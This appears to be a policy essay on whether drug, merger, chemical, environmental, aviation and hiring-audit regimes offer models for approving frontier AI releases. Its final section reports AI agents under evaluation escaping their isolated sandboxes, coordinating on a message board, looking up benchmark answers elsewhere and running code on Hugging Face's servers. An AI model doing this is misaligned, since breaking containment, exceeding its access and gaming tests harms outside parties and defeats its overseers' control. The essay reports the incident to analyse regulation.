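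Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2024. Officials now see more of developers' test results and run some tests of their own, but this doesn't solve the problem of estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

Carpenter and Ezell themselves reply that drug regulation didn't start with these conditions either. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act gave the government no power to stop a drug before sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in favour of such an agency, reports that officials tested Clark Stanley's "snake oil" liniment in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and that Stanley paid a $20 fine. The government began requiring approval before sale in 1938, and better statistics and clinical trials later made stricter review possible. European drug regulation, once looser than American, became stricter over time, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken the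 rules. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is a poor strategy if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

*Certified Safe* cites their article but reaches a more favourable conclusion. It recommends three urgent steps for governments that want effective approval regulation within a few years, and four more to pursue seriously before applying it to frontier models. The two works therefore agree that governments aren't ready to copy the FDA now, and differ mainly on how confidently governments should prepare to do so.

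The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues against requiring approval before AI products reach the market. Libertarian critics generally prefer self-regulation and lawsuits after harm occurs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies face both approval requirements and lawsuits, so governments can use both. Lawsuits also work best when there are survivors to sue and the developer can afford to pay the claim.

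An AI regulator could make its task more like the FDA's by approving a narrower claim, for example that a model's safeguards stop users from getting help with a specified list of cyberattacks. Testers could then measure how often the safeguards fail and how much effort bypassing them takes. Officials would still have to decide which failures matter, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that over Fable 5.

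## What do merger and chemical notifications show about waiting periods?

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. Companies that want to merge only have to notify the government and wait, and they may then go ahead unless officials take them to court. Makers of new chemicals once had a similar rule, but in 2016 Congress required them to wait for a decision. Chemical notifications therefore show what happens when a waiting period becomes an approval requirement.

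### How merger review works

US law prohibited harmful mergers long before companies had to report them. Competitors merged quietly and hoped their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time officials noticed, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. Even when the government could prove that a completed merger was illegal, courts often would not undo it. Congress responded to these "midnight mergers" with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to report large deals and wait before completing them.

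The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share responsibility for reviewing mergers. Whether companies must file notice of a deal depends on its value and sometimes on their size. In February 2025 the minimum value rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The law ties this threshold to the size of the economy, and the vast majority of deals are now not reviewed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021).

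Merging companies usually have to wait 30 days after both have filed. If officials need more information, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. Suppose two companies file on 1 March, receive a second request on 30 March and finish handing over their documents on 30 June. They may merge on 30 July if the government has not acted by then. They will have waited five months instead of 30 days, and part of that time depends on how quickly they respond to the request.

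The agencies can't refuse permission themselves and have to persuade a federal judge to stop a deal. The FTC did this when Edwards Lifesciences tried to buy JenaValve for $945 million. Only those two companies had clinical trials under way for a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal.

A lawsuit can change a deal even if the government loses. The FTC failed to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. But after the FTC sued, GTCR arranged to sell part of Biocoat, a competing business it already owned. The FTC credits its lawsuit for that sale.

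### Two thousand deals a year

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Officials could have issued a second request in 1,944 of these. They opened an initial investigation into 189, or just under 10 percent, and issued 41 second requests, or 2.1 percent. The rate was higher for the largest deals. Officials issued second requests for 4 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, compared with 4 of the 542 worth less than $300 million.

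The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals, including two that the companies were not required to report. They sued over five and settled another five as soon as they made their objections public. Companies abandoned four and restructured four after officials raised concerns. The FTC put the previous year's total at 32, but the two figures may not be comparable because the agencies say they now try to leave out deals that companies abandoned for unrelated reasons. Outsiders can't easily check this. The law firm Akin found in its *Agency Time Report* (2026) that official statements cover only a fraction of the second-request investigations that closed in 2025.

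The waiting period affects far more companies than enforcement does. In fiscal year 2025, companies asked officials to end it early for 911 deals, and officials agreed for 265. These requests suggest that many companies would have closed sooner without the law, although some may ask routinely, before they are ready to close.

Officials granted 80 percent of requests to shorten the wait in fiscal year 2016, but only 8 of 2,983 between 2022 and 2024. Researchers could estimate how much delay the waiting period causes by comparing how long similar deals took to close before and after officials nearly stopped granting requests.

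There may also be a limit on how many deals officials can examine. Reported deals rose from 1,637 in fiscal year 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal year 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The following year officials issued 47 second requests, for 1.6 percent of eligible deals, the lowest share in a decade. The additional deals may have been less worrying than usual, or the agencies may not have had enough staff to look into them.

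### What happened when small mergers became exempt

*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* explains that the minimum value for reporting a deal rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001. The ban on harmful mergers still applied to deals of every size. A $30 million merger that reduced competition was still illegal, but the companies no longer had to notify the government and wait before completing it.

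In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann found that after this change, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies' response to the lighter scrutiny.

His method, difference-in-differences, works like the earlier example of a raised AI threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that mergers between competitors rose from 100 to 160 a year among newly exempt deals, but only from 100 to 110 among deals that companies still had to report. A general merger boom would explain about 10 of the 60 additional exempt mergers, and the exemption would probably have caused the other 50.

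The result suggests that notification had been deterring mergers that never appeared in any official count, because before 2001 a company that expected trouble could choose not to propose the deal. The surveys of companies and lawyers described earlier suggested the same, but they relied on people's memories of what they had planned, whereas Wollmann looked at what companies did once they no longer had to notify.

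The comparison still has weaknesses. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, acknowledges that the enormous range of deal values is a potential concern. A recession or a fall in share prices may affect multi-billion-dollar mergers differently from $30 million ones, which would make large deals a poor guide to how small deals would have changed without the exemption. Some companies may also have kept a deal's price just under $50 million to avoid filing, so part of the rise could consist of deals that would otherwise have been larger. And because the exemption removed both the notice and the wait, the study can't show which of them had deterred companies.

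Another objection, from Stapp (2019) in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, is that more mergers between competitors are not necessarily bad, since some cut costs without raising prices. To show harm, researchers need to look at what happened to customers.

In later work on American dialysis clinics, Wollmann found that mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse, while the authorities policed reported mergers effectively. He estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis patients need frequent treatment close to home, so even a small merger can leave them with little choice of clinic. The benefits of reporting would probably be smaller in an industry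 where customers can easily buy from far away.

Share prices offer weaker evidence. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* found that when a deal fell below the threshold, the shares of the buyer and its competitors outperformed by more than they did in other mergers. If a merger only made the buyer more efficient, its competitors should suffer, so their gains suggest that investors expected less competition. But investors may also have bought the competitors' shares because they expected another takeover.

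Several other countries later relaxed their notification rules, and many of them show similar signs of unreported consolidation, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023).

### The price of not waiting

Companies are "gun jumping" if they complete a reportable merger or start running the other business before the waiting period ends. The maximum US penalty in 2025 was $53,088 a day. A company that ignored the whole 30-day wait would therefore owe at most about $1.6 million, which the hypothetical AI developer from earlier sections earns in less than four hours.

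In January 2025 the FTC accused three oil companies of gun jumping in a $1.4 billion takeover. EP Energy, the company being bought, had let its buyer and a related firm control important parts of its daily operations before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4 percent of the purchase price. Penalties can be much higher for repeated violations. In a case still in court, the government alleges that the investment firm KKR altered or withheld documents in some filings and failed to make others, and it puts the maximum penalty at more than $650 million.

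The daily fine is too small to explain by itself why companies wait to complete billion-dollar deals. They probably wait because defying the agencies would invite a lawsuit against the merger itself, and because a large acquisition is hard to hide. Officials follow the business press, and competitors and customers tell them about deals that companies should have reported. The agencies received 31 late filings in fiscal year 2025. They usually don't seek a penalty from a company that promptly reports its first accidental failure to file.

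### The 90-day notice for new chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make or import a new chemical must usually notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance. The EPA can extend the review by up to another 90 days if it has a good reason.

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company could begin producing a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and taken action against it. The EPA made formal findings on about 20 percent of notices. It "dropped" the other 80 percent from further review and let the chemicals go to market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

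The law also did not generally require a company to test a new chemical before submitting its notice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, therefore concluded in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the reviews gave only limited assurance that officials would identify the risks in time. The deadline and the lack of required testing favoured companies that knew little about their chemicals, because officials without data had trouble showing within the 90 days that a chemical was dangerous.

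In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production could start. If the EPA misses the deadline, the company has to keep waiting. Officials can also restrict a chemical because they have too little information to judge its risk, so missing data no longer helps the company.

### Before and after the change

The table compares outcomes under the two rules, using the EPA's figures for the later period and its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* for the earlier one.

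| Outcome | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 40,151 submitted | 2,267 completed |
| Orders that restricted a chemical or held it back | 1,729 (4%) | 1,024 (45%) |
| Rules on new uses, issued without an order | 1,557 (4%) | Not shown separately |
| Withdrawn by the company | 2,082 (5%), when the EPA was about to act | 466 (21%), for any reason |
| Total | 13% | 66% |

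The orders typically limit how much of a chemical a company can make, or how the company can use or dispose of it. A rule on new uses requires companies to notify the EPA before using the chemical in a significantly different way.

The increase from 13 to 66 percent exaggerates the effect of the reform, because the later figure counts every withdrawal, including those for commercial reasons. The EPA had also become more active before Congress changed the law. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, it received 1,883 notices and recorded 652 orders, new-use rules and withdrawals, or about 35 per 100 notices, though some of the rules may have concerned notices from earlier years. Orders alone, which are easier to compare, rose from about 5 per 100 notices in those three years to 45 after the reform.

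Counting only outright bans would understate how much the EPA restricts new chemicals. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the agency prohibited no new chemicals between June 2016 and May 2022, but it restricted hundreds. Orders to hold a chemical back until the company provides more information are also rare, and they are open to challenge. The EPA issued ten in fiscal year 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down nine of them.

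The law did not change during the later period, but its effect depended heavily on the officials in charge. The EPA allowed 62 percent of completed cases to go ahead without restrictions in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, but only 25 percent over the next four years. Companies can also apply for exemptions, for example for chemicals they make in small quantities. The EPA denied 7 of these applications in fiscal years 2018 through 2020 and 202 in the next three years.

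### The cost of having to decide

Under the new default, the EPA had to make about five times as many findings, but its funding for the work stayed roughly level for six years. The agency also applied the new rule to notices companies had already submitted, which restarted the review of 337 chemicals, according to the American Chemistry Council, an industry group.

The EPA soon fell behind. In the second half of 2016 it completed 66 percent of its reviews of these notices within 90 days. The share dropped to 7 percent in 2017 and never rose above 14 percent in the later years GAO examined. In early 2022, 90 percent of completed reviews had taken more than 180 days. EPA officials mainly blamed a lack of money and staff. The office responsible had 18 toxicologists in September 2021 and 19 a year later, and they also had to review chemicals already on the market. GAO agreed that staffing was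 a problem but criticised the EPA for not having a long-term plan to recruit and keep the experts it needed.

The same law did not delay every kind of product. In 2021 the EPA finished 97 percent of its reviews of new microorganisms on time. It completed only 32 of these reviews that year and restricted none of the microorganisms, so these cases may have been simpler.

By early 2026, 409 of the 446 new chemicals under EPA review had been waiting for more than 90 days, and 307 for at least a year, according to the American Chemistry Council. Companies cause some of this delay. In July 2025, according to the EPA, 145 of 436 active cases needed the submitting company to provide information or sign an order that the EPA had drafted.

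A regulator can also shorten the queue by approving more easily. In *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, Rizzuto reports that Dekleva, an EPA official who oversaw new chemicals in the first Trump administration, recalled the backlog falling from 500 applications in 2019 to 200 in 2021. The EPA also allowed most chemicals without restrictions in those years. Officials may have become more efficient or asked fewer hard questions. We can't tell which from the speed of review alone, because that depends on how safe the chemicals turned out to be.

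The delays may have discouraged companies from developing new chemicals. Companies submitted 589 ordinary notices in fiscal year 2015 and 167 in 2024. They also have to tell the EPA when they begin making or importing a new chemical. They did so about 400 times a year between 2010 and 2014, and 124 times in 2024. In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade association for chemical makers, 70 percent said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. The association published the survey while lobbying Congress to speed up reviews, so its members had a reason to emphasise the harm.

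The delays can't explain the whole decline. The number of new chemicals going into production had already fallen to 267 in fiscal year 2015, before the reform. The number of ordinary notices then halved, from 371 in fiscal year 2018 to 178 in fiscal year 2019, which began just as the EPA introduced a new system of fees.

Some of the lost products might have made people safer, because companies sometimes develop new chemicals to replace more dangerous ones, which stay in use during the review. In January 2026, House Republicans proposed making it harder for the EPA to ask for more time (Borst, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, 2026). Congress has since postponed changes to the law (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

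### What gives a notice its force

Merger law lets companies proceed if the government doesn't object within the waiting period, as the old chemical law did. But merger officials who lack information can issue a second request, and the companies can't complete the deal until they have answered it. The delay gives the companies a strong reason to cooperate. Under the old chemical law, the EPA could extend its review to at most 180 days, and companies did not have to fill gaps in the data before proceeding.

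| Notice | How long the company must wait | If officials don't respond | What officials must do to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger | 30 days, longer after a second request | It may proceed | Win in court |
| New US chemical before 2016 | 90 days, or up to 180 | It may proceed | Find an unreasonable risk and act |
| New US chemical since 2016 | Until the EPA decides | It must wait | Withhold the required finding |
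| Frontier model under the EU's AI Act | No wait | It may proceed | Act after release |

De Mooy's proposal to let an AI release go ahead when the waiting period ends would work better with something like a second request, which would pause the waiting period until the developer supplies the missing test results. The law would need to limit such requests, or officials could use them to delay a model indefinitely.

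Officials also need enough information at the start to know which cases deserve a closer look. The merger agencies say their old form, which dates back almost 50 years, doesn't collect enough information about modern deals. They introduced a longer one in February 2025, but a federal court struck it down a year later. The EU's notice for AI models has a similar weakness, because it has to show only that a model meets the threshold.

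Finally, companies have to believe that officials will act on the notices they receive. Merger officials stop few deals, but they win some of their cases, and companies that change or abandon a deal after an objection evidently take the threat of legal action seriously. If officials could not follow a notice with a lawsuit or an order, a company would have little reason to change its plans.

### How similar are these cases to AI?

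Far fewer companies develop frontier AI than propose mergers or new chemicals, so a regulator could examine every major release instead of 2 percent of them. But each review would need experts who are hard to hire, as toxicologists were for the EPA. A backlog would also do more damage, because a frontier model that waited a year for permission could be obsolete before anyone used it.

Merger officials have an easier task in one respect, because they can study existing sales, prices and customers and then ask a judge to apply a legal test that courts have used for decades. Courts have no comparable experience with the risks of AI models. An AI regulator that had to win a lawsuit within 30 days might therefore lose cases it would win with better evidence.

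Chemicals resemble AI more closely than mergers do, because officials must judge something new whose effects may be unknown even to its maker. But a chemical, like a drug, is a more stable product than an AI model. Chemical makers must also notify the EPA before production, which lets the agency protect the workers who make the substance. A notice due only before an AI model's release would come too late to cover internal deployment.

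The waiting period for mergers exists mainly because completed deals are hard to undo. That reasoning applies strongly to open-weight models, but less to a model that its developer can withdraw, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A waiting period for a model that can be withdrawn has to be justified by the harm it could do before anyone notices a problem.

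## When does a required review become a formality?

A waiting period helps only if someone examines the product and can act on what they find. US agencies must study a major project's environmental effects before approving it, but they may approve it however bad those effects are. Boeing needed a regulator's approval for its 737 MAX airliner, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. New York City requires employers to get an independent audit of some hiring software before they use it, but has done little to check whether they comply.

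### A duty to study the damage

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes or approves a major action that will significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the likely effects, any harm the agency can't avoid, and the alternatives. The agency publishes a draft, invites comments from the public and other agencies, and responds to them in the final version. The same agency then decides whether to go ahead.

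In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what the agency must do with the results. In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington state. The Forest Service studied five levels of development, from no resort to one for 10,500 skiers at a time. It expected 31 wildlife species on the mountain to decline in number and 24 to increase. The main worry was a herd of mule deer that winters in the valley below. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15 percent, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half.

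The Forest Service approved the second-largest version, for 8,200 skiers, and four organisations sued. An appeals court ruled that the agency had to work out how to protect the deer and the valley's air before it granted a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA requires an agency to discuss protective measures in reasonable detail but not to adopt any. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose every deer, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

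The Court still thought the studies were almost certain to affect decisions, because agencies would learn about problems before they had committed money, and other people would learn about them in time to respond. In the Methow Valley, for example, the county could limit wood stoves and keep new houses off the deer's winter range, which the Forest Service had no power to do. This was a prediction, and the Court did not examine how often impact statements had changed a project. Nobody ever built the resort, but opponents also fought it for years on other grounds, so its failure doesn't show that the impact statement worked.

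### Whether the studies change projects

Comparing an agency's draft statement with its final decision would miss any change the agency made before the draft. Suppose engineers plan a road through a wetland and realise that the impact statement will be long and probably attract a lawsuit. They may move the road before anyone starts writing, and the statement will then describe a harmless road that needed no changes. An agency also doesn't have to write a full statement if it adds enough protective measures to make the remaining effects insignificant.

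The political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service for his 1984 book *Making Bureaucracies Think*. He found that the environmental specialists hired to carry out the agencies' assessments could get projects changed, particularly early in the design. Their influence depended partly on outsiders who could criticise and sue the agency, because colleagues who ignored the specialists risked losing in court. His evidence explains how the duty can work, but two agencies are too few to show how much damage it has prevented nationally. In 1997 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality reviewed the Act's first 25 years, largely by asking people who had used it. Many said agencies started their assessments too late for the results to have their full effect.

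The Tellico Dam in Tennessee gives a clearer comparison between a duty to assess and a rule about outcomes. In 1972 a federal court stopped work on the dam because the Tennessee Valley Authority had not written an adequate impact statement. The authority wrote one, and the court let construction resume in 1973. Opponents then turned to the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise an endangered species. The dam threatened a small fish, the snail darter. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the dam, although it was almost finished. No further study could restart the work, so Congress had to pass an exemption in 1979.

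The duty to assess therefore delayed the dam, and the rule about outcomes blocked it until legislators changed the law. The second rule constrained a developer that had already decided to build. It isn't better in every case, since many people thought a nearly complete dam was worth more than the fish.

### Lawsuits and their limits

NEPA's force has come largely from the courts. A judge who finds an impact statement inadequate can set aside the project's approval until the agency corrects the statement, so opponents can delay a project for years even though they have no right to a better outcome. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* criticises some lower courts for turning a purely procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects", and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.

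The threat of a lawsuit can improve a project if the agency changes the parts that opponents would attack, but it can also just make the review document longer if the agency covers every conceivable effect so that no judge can find a gap.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such lawsuits harder to win. It voted 8–0 to reverse a lower court decision that had blocked an 88-mile freight railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*. Judges must now give agencies "substantial deference" on what an impact statement covers and in how much detail, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). Even if a judge finds a violation, the approval may stay in force while the agency does more analysis, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

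If Taylor was right about lawsuits, the ruling should make it harder for agency specialists to get projects changed. It may also cut delays that did nothing for the environment. Researchers could look for both effects by comparing similar projects planned before and after the ruling.

California's SB 53 also lets a developer release a model whatever its risk assessment shows, but it lacks NEPA's threat of delay. The state can seek a fine for an inadequate report, but the law does not provide for delaying the release until the developer corrects the report. European data-protection regulators, by contrast, can enforce the duty to assess by banning use of the data.

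### Boeing checks its own aircraft

Aircraft certification looks much stricter, because a manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. *Certified Safe* proposes the same kind of approval for frontier AI. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. When the 737 MAX was being developed, Boeing chose those employees, and they worked under Boeing managers.

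The MAX was an update of an older aircraft, with larger engines mounted further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was originally designed to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. This version responded to a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off.

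Boeing did not give the FAA an updated safety assessment of the more powerful version of MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. By then the FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the aircraft to Boeing, including approval of MCAS. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and officials agreed without knowing how powerful it had become. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software, because airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training.

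The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS because Boeing had given information about it in fragments to different groups. The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about safety concerns and not passed them on. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA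 about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

The FAA's arrangement for deciding what to delegate failed. Delegation alone can't explain the failure, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. The FAA needed to understand MCAS to know that it deserved a closer look, but it depended on Boeing for that understanding. It had also left the people who were supposed to represent it dependent on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

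### Giving the regulator its own view

Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and about significant changes to those systems. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical new design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also approves the individual employees of the manufacturer who act on its behalf. Managers who put improper pressure on those employees can face penalties.

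The FAA had already reviewed the redesigned MCAS more closely before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The new version compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't overpower the pilots, who must also train in a simulator. The closer review produced a safer design, but after two crashes the FAA and Boeing were under exceptional pressure to get it right. In 2024, an expert panel set up by the Act looked at ordinary practice and found that Boeing had reorganised its certification staff to protect them better, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them, for example over pay.

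Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Factories there had to have their emissions measured by private auditors, whom they normally chose and paid themselves. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

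The same arrangement could work for frontier AI, including the yearly audits that Illinois requires. A regulator could charge developers a fee, assign the auditor from an approved list and repeat some of the tests. Developers would also need to tell the regulator about late changes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company is the first to judge whether a change to a released model is serious enough to need a new assessment, as Boeing was with MCAS.

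### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves even more to the organisations it regulates. It prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

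The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For example, if it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers don't have to act on the results, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Like NEPA, the law therefore requires a review but doesn't require anyone to act on what it finds. Its supporters expected publicity to make up for this, because applicants could avoid biased tools and employers would look for fairer ones.

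*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early test of that idea. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of these employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent other parts of the job market.

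Even where the documents existed, they were hard to find. Some were in website footers, and others were among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. None of the published reports explained enough to help an applicant decide what to do.

### Why nobody could prove a violation

The low numbers suggest widespread disobedience, though the study could not show that any particular employer had broken the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two banks use the same program to rank job applicants. A bank that gives the ranking 60 percent of the weight in its decision needs an audit, but one that gives the ranking 40 percent and an interview 60 percent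 doesn't. Applicants can't see how much weight the ranking gets, and the law provides no formal way to challenge a bank's own classification of the program.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from the difficulty of telling whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law. The employer may instead have no such tool, have decided that its tool isn't covered, or still be looking for an auditor. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

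The number of published audits therefore can't give a compliance rate. Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. If only those 14 used tools covered by the law, compliance was 100%, but if half of the 267 did, it was about 10%. The public record doesn't show which figure is closer.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that contained two ratios below 0.8, possibly because it had stopped using the tool. We would expect this pattern if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they were.

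An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it, because the city's maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year and a discrimination case based on the published audit could cost far more. Unlike the firm in Figueroa and colleagues' model, New York's employers can't lawfully skip the research, but they can still try to keep the results private.

The number of public audits remained small. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. Audit quality also depends heavily on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

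The law did change some decisions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using automated tools, even without enforcement. In *Null Compliance*, one employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools may not have made hiring fairer, since employers don't have to audit the people who replace the software.

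### An enforcer that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She said it had not had many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

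A December 2025 audit by New York's State Comptroller gives reason to doubt that violations were as rare as complaints. When auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

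The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, though these were not proven violations. Since the documents were identical, the difference must lie in how each office reviewed them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations, and the Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the recommended remedies, which include more systematic checks and finding leads without relying on complaints. The department accepted most of the recommendations.

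The department has since become a stronger enforcer under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The same month it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, which must also set up a system that lets workers send trip details directly to the department. That case was about delivery workers' pay, but it shows that the department can get strong results when it has its own data. The same approach would be harder under Local Law 144 as long as employers decide for themselves which tools are covered and the city keeps no central register of audits.

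Illinois, by contrast, has made it a civil rights violation since January 2026 for employers to use AI in hiring and other employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not they have published anything about it. Employers there have to act on bias, not just assess it, though it is too early to tell whether they have changed their tools.

The computation thresholds in EU and Californian law partly avoid New York's problem, because a developer can't get below them by describing its product differently. The US government's voluntary review is more like Local Law 144. Its threshold is classified, so if a developer releases a model without submitting it, outsiders can't tell whether the developer skipped the review or the model didn't meet the threshold.

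## How can a model avoid or outrun a release requirement?

New York's employers could often decide that the hiring law didn't cover their software. Laws on releasing AI models have similar limits, and a developer can fall outside them even when acting in good faith. It may use a model for months without releasing it, or make the model much more capable after a review. Reviews also take time, and the most capable model often changes from one month to the next.

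### A breach before any release

A law that applies at release can't prevent harm a model does before then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. (An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the breach to Internal Model 1, a research model the company never intended to release.

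OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used weaker safeguards than customers get, to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents on isolated virtual computers. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. Agents searched outside systems for answers. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained a limited amount of private data.

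A developer can't warn a regulator about behaviour it hasn't understood. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. One OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. US officials had tested that model before its general release on 9 July, but a review of upcoming releases gave them no reason to examine Internal Model 1.

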